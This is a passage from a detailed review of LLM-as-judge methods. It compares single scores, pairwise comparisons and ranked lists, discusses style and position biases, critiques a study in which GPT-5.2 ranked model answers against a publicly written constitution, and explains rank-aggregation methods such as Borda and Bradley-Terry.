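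GPT-4o's list was about three points worse when it had to judge every pair first. The researchers suggest that judging the pairs, like writing an explanation, commits the model to one line of thought and discards its uncertainty. This suggestion fits poorly with their own figures, in which written explanations slightly improved GPT-4o's single scores and its choices between two answers on MT-Bench. The final list may instead have repeated mistakes from the pairwise verdicts, which were only 80.8% accurate. GPT-4o saw each pair in one order only and gave no reasons for its choices.

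The direct list also did better on two other collections. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, maths and safety, each with three good answers and three subtly flawed ones. The answers also differ in style, from concise to detailed and from plain to formatted text, so a judge that rewards presentation will make mistakes. The direct list ranked the good answer above the flawed one in 69.9% of comparisons, compared with 62.4% for the list written after the pairwise verdicts. Guessing would give 50%. A judge that orders MT-Bench answers well can therefore still miss a small or well-presented flaw.

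The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a collection with seven answers to each prompt, and had GPT-4o label the answers by comparing them in pairs. The test therefore measures how well GPT-4o's lists match its own pairwise choices, without any human judgement. The direct list matched 86.1% of these choices, and the list written after the pairs matched 82.2%. Even the direct list reversed about one in seven, which is a Kendall's tau of about 0.72.

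Wang and colleagues reported only list results for Nectar and RM-Bench, so the evidence that lists do as well as pairs comes from one judge and one set of human votes. The direct list was also the version most affected by the order of the answers in the prompt. The researchers did not ask their three smaller judges for lists, partly because the task is so hard, and they recommend that such models score answers one at a time. A stronger judge than GPT-4o, which is now an old model, may handle long lists better, but this experiment can't show by how much.

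### Why single scores lose information

Part of the gap between scores and comparisons comes from ties. When GPT-4o gave no explanation first, its most likely scores were equal for 21% of the MT-Bench pairs, and each tie earned only half a point. When the scores differed, the higher one went to the answer humans preferred nearly 89% of the time. Using mean scores broke the ties and matched the human choice in about 62% of them, which accounts for almost all of the rise from 80.5% to 83.2%. Ties also help explain why Zheng and colleagues, who left them out, found scores and comparisons equally accurate in 2023.

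Ties don't explain the whole gap, because pairs kept a lead of about three points over the mean scores. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar lead on 358 pairs of chat answers, again using probability-weighted scores. GPT-4 judged 88.5% of the pairs correctly when it scored each answer alone and 95.8% when it saw both. For GPT-4o the figures were 90.2% and 93.9%. A second answer can show the judge what a better answer would contain, which it otherwise has to work out from the first answer alone.

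Single scores also bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges scored answers to 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Two of the larger judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. The researchers attribute this to most answers looking strong when judged alone.

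They reported how often each judge gave the preferred answer a higher score, and how often it gave that answer a score at least as high. The difference between the two rates is the share of ties. Four of the judges show how widely the results varied:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama, 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
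| Selene, 70B | 1–5 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| Selene, 70B | 1–10 | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Llama's figure was only 50.1% because it often gave both answers the same score on the five-point scale, not because it chose at random. When its scores differed, its preference matched GPT-4's about 87% of the time. All of these figures measure agreement with another model's preferences, so they are better evidence about ties than about accuracy.

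A longer scale helps only if the judge can use the extra steps accurately. Moving Llama from a five-point scale to a ten-point one cut its tie rate by 15.4 percentage points, and 11.1 of those points went to the answer that GPT-4 preferred. InternLM2.5 lost even more ties, but they split almost evenly between the two answers, so its finer scores added about as many errors as correct verdicts.

When scores fall in such a narrow band, small changes can reorder the answers. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every answer ten times, using the model's usual random sampling. The steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady 40% to 50%. Calculating the score directly from the model's probabilities avoids this variation, because the same prompt then gives the same result.

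The researchers also tried to build long rankings from single scores. They collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and had GPT-5-mini rank all 22. They then measured how closely each judge's scores reproduced that order, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Llama's correlation was 0.30 with ordinary scores on either scale and 0.45 with probability-weighted scores. Probability weighting also raised Selene's correlation from 0.42 on the five-point scale to 0.48, but it failed for Qwen3 14B, whose correlation fell from 0.40 on the ten-point scale to −0.15.

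None of these correlations is high, but GPT-5-mini's ranking is an uncertain standard to compare against. The model had to rank 22 answers without ties, so some of its choices between similar answers were probably arbitrary. The low agreement might come from weak scores, noise in the long ranking, or both, and there was no human ranking to help determine which.

Wang and colleagues tried an even finer scale, asking GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99. It strongly favoured multiples of five. When it scored without explaining first, its most likely scores still tied on 22% of MT-Bench pairs, so the finer scale didn't help. When it explained first, ties fell to 8% and the probability-weighted mean reached 84.8% accuracy. That is only two points below the direct list, whereas the simplest version of single scoring was more than six points below.

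### Fine-grained scores against lists of documents

Research on search engines supports the view that coarse scales have made scores look worse than they are. Much of the earlier work let the judge call a document only relevant or irrelevant, then compared the result with a full ranking. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison fairer by using a scale from 0 to 10. A Likert scale is a rating scale with a fixed number of steps.

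For every search query, the researchers took the top 100 documents from a keyword search and had a judge reorder them by relevance. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B on ten public collections, giving 40 combinations of model and collection. A hundred documents were too many for one list, so the judge ranked smaller groups and a sorting procedure combined the results. The researchers scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

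Averaged over the ten collections, GPT-4o scored 0.527 with two labels, 0.571 with eleven labels and 0.585 with lists. Using eleven labels instead of two closed about three quarters of the gap with lists. Across all four judges, lists were significantly better than eleven labels in only 9 of the 40 combinations of judge and collection, all on three collections: DBPedia, SciFact and News.

The other 31 results don't show that the two methods are equal. Lists had the higher GPT-4o score in nine of the ten collections, though the difference was statistically clear in only three. A small but fairly general advantage would produce that pattern.

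A second test by Godfrey and colleagues favoured lists more strongly. Models may have seen the public collections during training, and a model that remembers the right documents could do well in either format, hiding any difference between the formats. The researchers therefore wrote and gathered 334 queries about US tax law, and experts labelled the documents after the models' training cutoffs. Lists were significantly better in all but one of the comparisons, though the lead was small for GPT-4o and Claude.

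Scoring may also suit search documents better than chat answers. A search returns many documents that have nothing to do with the query, and a judge can reject those without seeing the rest. Several good models answering the same prompt will mostly produce relevant, competent replies, so ranking them depends more on small differences. In the search experiments, lists used about 3.4 times as much text as scores because the sorting procedure made the judge read many documents more than once. Six chat answers fit in a single list, so the judge reads each of them once.

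### When comparison magnifies style

A judge that compares answers side by side detects smaller differences, but some of those differences have nothing to do with quality. Jeong and colleagues compare this to an employer who needs a strong engineer, interviews Alice and Bob together, and picks Alice because she speaks more fluently, although Bob has better technical skills. Fluency might have counted for less if the employer had assessed each candidate alone against the job description.

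Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with answers that differed in style but not in quality. They adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, so that each asked a question and gave three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword. They then produced pairs of answers that followed every instruction, with one answer in each pair rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. They told the judges to consider only the formatting instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

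Their second experiment used ordinary MT-Bench answers. They first recorded which answer each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. They counted the verdict as flipped if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. The judges were two small and two large open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

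| Result across the four judges | Single scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly recorded a tie between equally good answers | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| Verdict flipped after a change of style | 9–10% | 32–38% |

The larger judges were no less susceptible to assertive answers when comparing pairs. The 70B Llama judge changed its verdict in 42.5% of cases when the losing answer was made more assertive, compared with 7% when it scored the answers separately. The researchers then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking built from pairs and moved less in the ranking built from scores.

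Some of this steadiness comes from giving many answers the same score, which also produces the ties that make scores uninformative. A judge that gives almost every answer an 8 won't change its score because of tone, but it may not raise its score for a better argument either. The flip test can't distinguish resistance to tone from insensitivity to quality, since the researchers did not measure how often a real improvement changed the verdict. They also had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the pairwise flips may reflect ordinary inconsistency in judging close answers.

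Another of their tests counts against this explanation. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all of them. The judge usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the judge's accuracy fell sharply in pairs, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed with single scores. So the scores were sensitive to faults when the judge had a concrete rule to check.

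Jeong and colleagues found that the better format depends on the material. They used 1,131 human verdicts from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar, a collection built to mislead judges. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but departs from it. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists nine uses of AI in different fields.

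| Judge | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, pairs | LLMBar, scores | LLMBar, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Judges did better when comparing pairs of ordinary answers, but scoring each answer separately worked better when some answers were misleading. The MT-Bench figures are lower than those of Wang and colleagues partly because this test included human ties, which a judge had to match exactly. On LLMBar, GPT-3.5 did 16.3 points worse when comparing answers than when scoring them, while GPT-4o did only 1.9 points worse, or about six pairs out of 319. Using a stronger judge seems to remove most of the problem with this kind of misleading answer. The large Llama and Qwen models in the other study improved much less, so style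 may still affect more capable judges in some ways.

Identifying an answer's weakness often did not stop GPT-3.5 from choosing that answer. Jeong and colleagues asked the model to set out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described the weakness of the answer it chose.

Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge assess each answer separately in writing before comparing them. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on LLMBar from 36.1% to 54.2%, and that of a small Llama model from 48.6% to 70.8%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. Accuracy on MT-Bench changed little for GPT-4o and fell by about 2.6 points for GPT-4. A judge could assess six answers separately before ranking them, but the researchers tried the method only on pairs.

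The judge's accuracy depends on the wording of the task as well as the number of answers shown. RewardBench, one of the collections that Wang and colleagues used, has a set of difficult chat questions drawn partly from LLMBar. GPT-4o judged 79.8% of these correctly when it scored each answer alone, using probability-weighted scores and no explanation. Its accuracy was 70.8% when it scored two answers together but 79.4% when it only chose between them, so comparing answers didn't always make the judge easier to mislead.

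When a judge ranks a list, the order it gives two answers can also depend on the other answers. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama judges rank answers A, B and C, then rank them again with C replaced by a different answer, D. The order of A and B should have stayed the same. The 70B judge reversed it in 7.1% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. The 8B judge did so in 10.5% and 17.0% of cases. Whether one model ranks above another can therefore depend on which other models are in the list.

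These experiments work because the researchers could separate style from quality, which is much harder with a normative prompt. An assertive tone adds nothing to a correctly formatted answer about paying taxes. In an answer about assisted dying, it may be a fault if it hides a serious disagreement, or a merit if the user asked for a clear recommendation. When a judge ranks several thoughtful answers to such a question, it will be hard to tell whether it ranked them by their reasoning or their style.

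### What a list leaves out

A ranking always puts one answer first, even if every answer is bad. Suppose all three replies to the novelist's friend had advised her to lie. The judge would still have to rank one of them first, and the order wouldn't show that all three were bad. Similarly, ranking models by how well they follow a principle can't show whether any of them follows it well enough.

A ranking also leaves out the size of the gaps between answers. Scores of 9, 8 and 2 produce the same ranking as scores of 9, 3 and 2, although the second answer is close to the best in the first case and close to the worst in the second.

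For all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, Wang and colleagues recorded the average human vote as a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an even split, and calculated the squared difference from the judge's prediction. A strict list can predict only 0 or 1, so its error is 0.25 on every evenly split pair, whichever answer it puts first. The direct list had an average error of 0.168. A judge that called every pair even would never be confidently wrong, and its average error would have been at least 0.156.

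Using the probabilities behind the list reduced its error to 0.133. GPT-4o's error was lower with probability-weighted single scores (0.097) and with pairwise choices on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse" (0.087). The list was therefore as good as the pairs at identifying the winner when voters agreed, but worse at showing which comparisons were close. These probabilities measure the judge's uncertainty rather than the size of the gap, since a judge can be certain that one answer is slightly better.

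Scores can in principle show that every answer is poor. But a judge that gives rejected answers 7 or 8 out of 10 will rarely score every answer low unless the prompt defines each number. Godfrey and colleagues defined the numbers on their relevance scale and had judges return a score for every document along with the ranked list. With GPT-4o, adding the scores made no significant difference to the order in nine of the ten collections and lowered NDCG@10 by less than 0.01 in the tenth.

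The scores were less dependable when the judge gave them as part of a list. Godfrey and colleagues used two standard measures to test how well the scores separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. At least one list method beat separate scoring in 10 of the 40 combinations of judge and collection, while both did worse in 15 to 17, depending on the measure. Asking for scores alongside a ranking takes little extra work, but scoring each answer separately may better show whether any of them is good enough.

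## GPT-5.2 ranks five models against a public constitution

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank five models' answers to 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 judged the answers on qualities such as respect and fairness, using a constitution that about 1,000 US adults had helped write. The rankings put the models in a clear order, which mostly held when the ranking was repeated. The paper reports no comparison with human rankings, so the result depends on an argument for trusting GPT-5.2 as a judge.

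### Five versions of one model

The experiment was about whose preferences should shape a model. Developers often train models on the choices of whoever signs up to rate answers, and those people may not resemble the public. Sana and colleagues tried to correct for this with sortition, the method citizens' assemblies use to pick members by lottery while meeting demographic quotas. Their data came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations that records each rater's background and preferences.

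All five models began as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers left one copy unchanged and trained the other four to favour the answers raters had preferred.

| Model | Raters | Pairs of answers | Whose preferences counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | none | no one's |
| Full | 1,394 | 57,750 | all raters, unweighted |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | all raters, weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery |
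| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | a subset that PRISM marks as representative of the US |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | one panel from the lottery, matched to US adults on seven traits |

GPT-5.2 ranked the Hard Panel model first, followed by US-Rep, Soft Panel, Full and Base. It placed the Hard Panel model's answer above Full's in 61.8% of rankings and above US-Rep's in 57.6%. It placed Soft Panel's answer above Full's in only 52.0% of rankings, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The order was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama models of one and three billion parameters.

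Repetition during training, rather than representativeness, may explain the Hard Panel's lead. Each trained model went through 3,538 training steps, enough to cover the full dataset twice, but the US-Rep model saw each of its pairs about 12 times and the Hard Panel model about 20 times. The judge's order therefore also matches the amount of repetition. The two models with small datasets had changed more during training, so the researchers retrained them for fewer steps. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the Hard Panel model had still seen each pair about 12 times.

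Soft Panel and Full avoid this problem because they were trained on the same pairs for the same number of steps and differed only in how much each rater's choices counted. Comparing them is therefore the cleanest test of the researchers' idea, but this comparison also has the narrowest margin, so it is the result that an error by the judge could most easily overturn.

### A constitution made from votes

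An AI constitution is a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) built one from public votes. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were broadly representative by age, gender, income and region and had at least some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website for finding points of agreement, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

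Huang and colleagues wanted principles with support across the whole sample, so that a large group could not outvote a small one. They used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, then multiplied the estimated agreement rates of the two groups:

group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. One that everyone in group A but only half of group B supports scores 0.50, even if group A is much larger. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution the AI company Anthropic had written for its Claude models. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand and ended with 75 principles.

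Huang and colleagues also reworded the statements because their training method has a model choose between two answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The participants had voted on how an AI should behave in general, without comparing any answers, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it.

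Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists all 75 clauses, which demand very different things of a judge:

| The judge must choose the response that... | What makes this easy or hard |
|---|---|
| "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" | A fact-checker could settle many cases. |
| "gives clear and concise answers" | Length is part of what the clause is about. |
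| "has the least jealousy towards humans" | Most answers will show no jealousy at all. |
| "least promotes extreme beliefs" | People disagree about which beliefs are extreme. |
| "has the most good qualities" | The judge has to decide which qualities are good. |

The clauses can also conflict. One calls for the most creative response, and the next calls for facts rather than opinion. Huang and colleagues did not settle how to trade off the principles. They gave them all equal weight, although some probably matter more to people.

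Sana and colleagues kept the clauses' equal weights by writing 40 questions for each. At least seven clauses concern truth, accuracy or misinformation, so those subjects account for at least 280 of the 3,000 questions, while privacy has one clause of its own and 40 questions. A model's overall rank therefore depends partly on how many similar clauses remained after the merging.

### From 75 clauses to 15,000 lists

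GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause. Each question had to make sense without any earlier conversation. The five models answered every question by always choosing the most likely next word, so each model produced one fixed answer per question.

GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers from best to worst five times for each pairing of clause and question, with the answers in a new random order each time. This produced 15,000 rankings. Each ranking covers ten pairs of answers, so together they gave about 150,000 pairwise comparisons. Comparing every pair directly in both orders would have taken 60,000 calls, four times as many, and would have compared each pair only twice instead of five times.

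The researchers give three reasons for using this method. Citing the 2023 MT-Bench study, they say strong LLM judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. They say an LLM judge is particularly appropriate here because the constitution contains "abstract normative principles rather than single 'correct' answers". They also describe listwise ranking as "a direct way to compare competing responses to the same prompt".

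### Does the lack of a correct answer favour a list?

A judge can score responses one at a time even when there is no correct answer. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this with rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its judges received one rule, examples of good and bad answers, and a single response, and decided whether the response followed the rule.

Some of those rules began as comparisons. Anthropic's original constitution asks a model to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a rule for a single response and added examples of answers that followed or broke it. The clauses of the public constitution are also comparisons, so researchers could convert many of them the same way.

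Models can also give finer scores. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, GPT-4.1 used a five-point scale, and its scores were within one point of the two human raters' scores on 97% and 98% of answers. OpenAI combined ranking and scoring by having human participants rank answers to value-laden prompts and then rate the importance of separate criteria from −10 to 10.

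The better argument for ranking is that it doesn't require a fixed standard. To score answers out of 10 for respect, a judge has to know what each score means and apply it consistently, whereas to rank two answers it only has to decide which is more respectful. When Bell, Zhang and colleagues trained models to follow principles supplied with the prompt (*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, 2026), they dropped an earlier method's rating for each principle because such ratings were inefficient and hard to calibrate, and relied largely on comparisons between answers.

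Rankings can also separate answers that would pass the same yes-or-no test. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) checked responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. In one case, a user wanted instructions for building self-defence tools. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. All the responses passed, although some were much more useful than others.

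A ranking would put the more useful refusals first, but the rule itself might not justify that order. The clause about jealousy has the same problem. If none of the five answers shows jealousy, the judge must still rank them, and may do so by general quality or fluency. Its rankings may even be consistent, and they will count as evidence about how well the models follow the clause.

Bell and colleagues counted serious violations separately from win rates because a comparison shows only which answer is better. Sana and colleagues report only relative results, which may be enough to compare ways of choosing raters, but not for a developer to judge whether any of the five models was fit to use.

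The lack of a correct answer also makes the judge's mistakes harder to find. If GPT-5.2 misjudges which answer is least extreme, only a comparison with other raters can reveal it, which is a reason to collect human verdicts whichever format the judge uses.

### Does agreement on helpfulness carry over to principles?

The 2023 votes recorded which chatbot answers people preferred, so they aren't direct evidence of how well a judge applies a clause. Studies of compliance suggest that agreement can be just as high when the rule is specific.

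*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable dynamics in AI, asked six people and a judge whether each of 90 model responses contained a particular violation. The judge agreed with the people on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), and the people agreed with one another on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). Looking for a specific violation left the raters less room for personal taste than voting between two chatbots does.

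*The Culture Within* (2026) found similar agreement on whether responses fitted a documented cultural norm. One of its two judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15 of 105 labels and was stricter than they were in 13 of those cases. It accepted 48.6% of the responses, while the annotators accepted 59.0%.

A judge's strictness would not affect the ranking if it took the same number of points off every answer, but it could if the judge were stricter towards some styles than others. An agreement rate can't distinguish between these cases, because it counts disagreements without showing which model they help.

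The closest parallel to the public constitution study is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which did collect human rankings. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of five to 20 value-laden prompts. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They agreed with it less often on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

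This is encouraging evidence for using models to rank whole lists, but it doesn't isolate the judge's accuracy. People ranked the answers by their own preferences, while the model applied the Spec, so a disagreement could mean that the model misread the Spec or that the person disliked the rule. OpenAI also warns that the Spec leaves so much open that the rankings depend on which model interprets it.

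Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge model can matter. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the complete Model Spec and judged 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42 across all three. Claude flagged 48.1% of responses as a problem, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%.

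Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than careless mistakes. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established science conflicted with the Spec's accuracy requirement. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which principles conflicted, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary questions.

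A judge can also follow the wording of a rule too closely. Under the Model Spec, a model should help prevent imminent harm, but offer only general advice and admit its lack of training. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life. The researchers thought the responses served the rule's purpose, and they blamed the rule's narrow wording for the failing grades.

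Most of the public clauses are one short sentence, with none of the examples that accompany the Model Spec. GPT-5.2 may agree well with people about which answer contains fewer errors or less abuse, but there is much less reason to expect agreement about which is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Bell and colleagues, who checked their judge against people, kept medical and financial prompts but left out legal ones because they had trouble validating the judge on them. A judge that works in one area may need a new check in another, and Sana and colleagues averaged over 75 clauses without such a check.

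### What the checks measured

Sana and colleagues did test whether GPT-5.2's rankings were stable and whether position or length affected them.

| Check | Result | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between rankings of the same answers | 0.776 | 1 |
| Fleiss' kappa for the choice of first place | 0.710 | 1 |
| First-place rate by position in the prompt | 17.9% to 22.4% | 20% in every position |
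| Correlation between position and final rank | 0.047 | 0 |
| Share of pairs won by the longer answer | 53.7% | 50%, if length is unrelated to quality |
| Correlation between length in words and final rank | −0.044 | 0, on the same condition |

A tau of 0.776 means that two rankings of the same five answers agreed on the order of about 89% of the ten pairs. GPT-5.2 produced all five rankings, although the paper calls this agreement between judges. The model ran at temperature 0, which removes most random variation from its output, so the main difference between runs was the order in which the answers were presented. Tau therefore measures how consistently one judge ranked the answers when that order changed. Tiwari's small judge was even more consistent but still agreed poorly with people.

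Some pairs may also be less stable than the average. Four of the ten pairs in each list include the Base model, which finished last. If GPT-5.2 had ordered those four the same way every time, it would have reversed about 19% of the other six between one ranking and the next.

An answer's position in the list had a small effect on its ranking. With 15,000 rankings, chance alone would rarely move a position's first-place rate more than about 0.7 points from 20%, so the observed range of 17.9% to 22.4% reflects a real bias. But every model's answers appeared in random positions, so the bias made individual rankings less reliable without consistently favoring any model.

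Shuffling can't cancel a bias towards longer answers, because moving an answer doesn't change its length. But length explains little of Hard Panel's lead. If longer answers win 53.7% of the time whichever models are compared, a model whose answers were always longer would win only that often through length alone, compared with Hard Panel's 61.8%. Length alone could explain Soft Panel's 52.0% if Soft Panel gave the longer answer to about 77% of the questions. The paper doesn't rule this out, because it reports the effect of length only for all models together.

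These checks cover only two surface features. GPT-5.2 may also favour a certain tone, as the judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues did, or a certain format or degree of caution. All five models were versions of Llama, so GPT-5.2 did not judge its own answers. It did write the questions, however, so its reading of a clause shaped both the questions and the rankings. If it took "extreme beliefs" to mean mainly political ones, it would write political questions and reward political caution, and asking it to rank the answers again would not reveal this narrow reading.

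Ahmed and colleagues also used one model, GPT-4.1, to write and help select their prompts. They manually checked a small random sample, then scored the answers with judges from three companies. Sana and colleagues could easily add other judges to their evaluation. Human judging would be a stronger test because models can share the same mistakes, but they leave it to future work. They also say that human oversight remains important before drawing high-stakes conclusions.

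### How a 52% win rate could point the wrong way

Whether an error in judging matters depends on whether it favours one model. Suppose that people who applied the clauses carefully would prefer Soft Panel's answer on a share p of the questions. Suppose also that the judge picks the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever model wrote it. Soft Panel's observed win rate is then

observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

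As long as e is below 50%, this kind of error moves the result towards 50% but doesn't change which model is ahead, apart from chance variation. With an error rate of 20%, an observed rate of 52.0% means the true rate is about 53.3%, so the judge's errors make Soft Panel's lead look smaller than it is.

Now suppose the judge is biased toward something in Soft Panel's style, such as a slightly more formal tone. It still makes a mistake on 20% of the questions where Soft Panel's answer is better, but because of this bias, it makes a mistake on 27.5% of the questions where Full's answer is better. The table applies these invented error rates to 3,000 questions.

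| | Random error | Shared bias towards Soft Panel's style |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where people would prefer Soft Panel | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| The judge also chooses Soft Panel | 1,280 (80%) | 1,120 (80%) |
| Questions where people would prefer Full | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| The judge wrongly chooses Soft Panel | 280 (20%) | 440 (27.5%) |
| Soft Panel's total wins | 1,560 (52.0%) | 1,560 (52.0%) |

The observed result is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column people would prefer Full on 53.3% of the questions. A 7.5-point difference between the judge's two error rates is enough to reverse the order.

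More rankings from GPT-5.2 would not reveal this. If it tends to rank formal answers higher, it will tend to do so in all five rankings of a question, and a majority vote will preserve the mistake. More questions would narrow the confidence interval around the 52.0% in both columns, but that interval, 50.6% to 53.4%, reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions and doesn't measure whether people would agree with the rankings. Repeating the experiment with smaller Llama models doesn't remove the problem either, because GPT-5.2 also judged those answers and the same training methods may have produced the same differences in style.

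Bias alone would have to be much stronger to produce the Hard Panel's lead. Suppose people had no overall preference between the Hard Panel and Full models, and the judge again made mistakes on 20% of the questions where the Hard Panel's answer was better. The judge would then have to make mistakes on about 44% of the questions where Full's answer was better to give the Hard Panel a 61.8% win rate. A bias that strong is possible, but a modest sample of human verdicts should reveal it.

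Measuring a win rate to within five points would take about 400 human verdicts, each on a different question. That would be enough to test whether people also prefer the Hard Panel's answers to Full's by a margin close to the one in GPT-5.2's rankings. Soft Panel's lead is about two points, and measuring its win rate to within two points would take about 2,400 verdicts.

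## Turning thousands of ranked lists into one order of models

GPT-5.2's 15,000 rankings did not all agree, so Sana and colleagues had to combine them into one order of models. They used six methods, got the same order from each, and highlighted that consistency in their abstract. But several of the methods must agree for mathematical reasons, so the consistency is weaker evidence than it appears. The rankings also come in sets of five about the same question, so 15,000 overstates the number of independent rankings.

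### Methods that count

The Borda count gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it. In a list of five, first place earns four points and last place earns none.

Borda score of i = Σ over all rankings (number of answers ranked below i)

The Copeland method takes one pair of answers at a time and checks which of the two most rankings prefer.

Copeland score of i = number of answers that i beats in a majority of rankings

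The Kemeny-Young method chooses the order with the smallest total Kendall distance from all the rankings, as defined in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014). The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently.

Kemeny-Young order = the order C that minimises Σ d(r, C) over all rankings r

Suppose a judge ranks three answers five times. It gives the order A, B, C three times and the order B, C, A twice.

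| Method | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 | 3×0 + 2×1 = 2 | B, A, C |
| Copeland, majority wins | 2 (beats B 3–2 and C 3–2) | 1 (beats C 5–0) | 0 | A, B, C |

For Kemeny-Young, the order A, B, C matches three of the rankings exactly and reverses two pairs in each of the other two, for a total distance of 4. The order B, A, C has a total of 5, and the other four orders have totals from 6 to 11. Kemeny-Young therefore ranks A first, as Copeland does.

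A is the Condorcet winner: it beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. It loses the Borda count because two of the five rankings put it last, while B never finishes below second. Both results are valid, because Borda favors the answer with the best average rank, while the majority methods favor one that beats each rival in most rankings. The Borda result also depends on which rivals are included. Without C, A would beat B by three points to two.

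### Methods that fit a model

The other three methods assume that chance plays a part in each ranking, then look for the values that make the observed rankings most likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a positive strength π. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the probability that i beats j as

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

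An answer twice as strong as another should therefore beat it two times out of three. In the invented example, the fitted strengths are about 1.36 for B, 1 for A and 0.29 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, although A beat B in three of the five rankings. Because the model gives each answer a single strength, it can't represent both A's narrow majority over B and B's better record against C.

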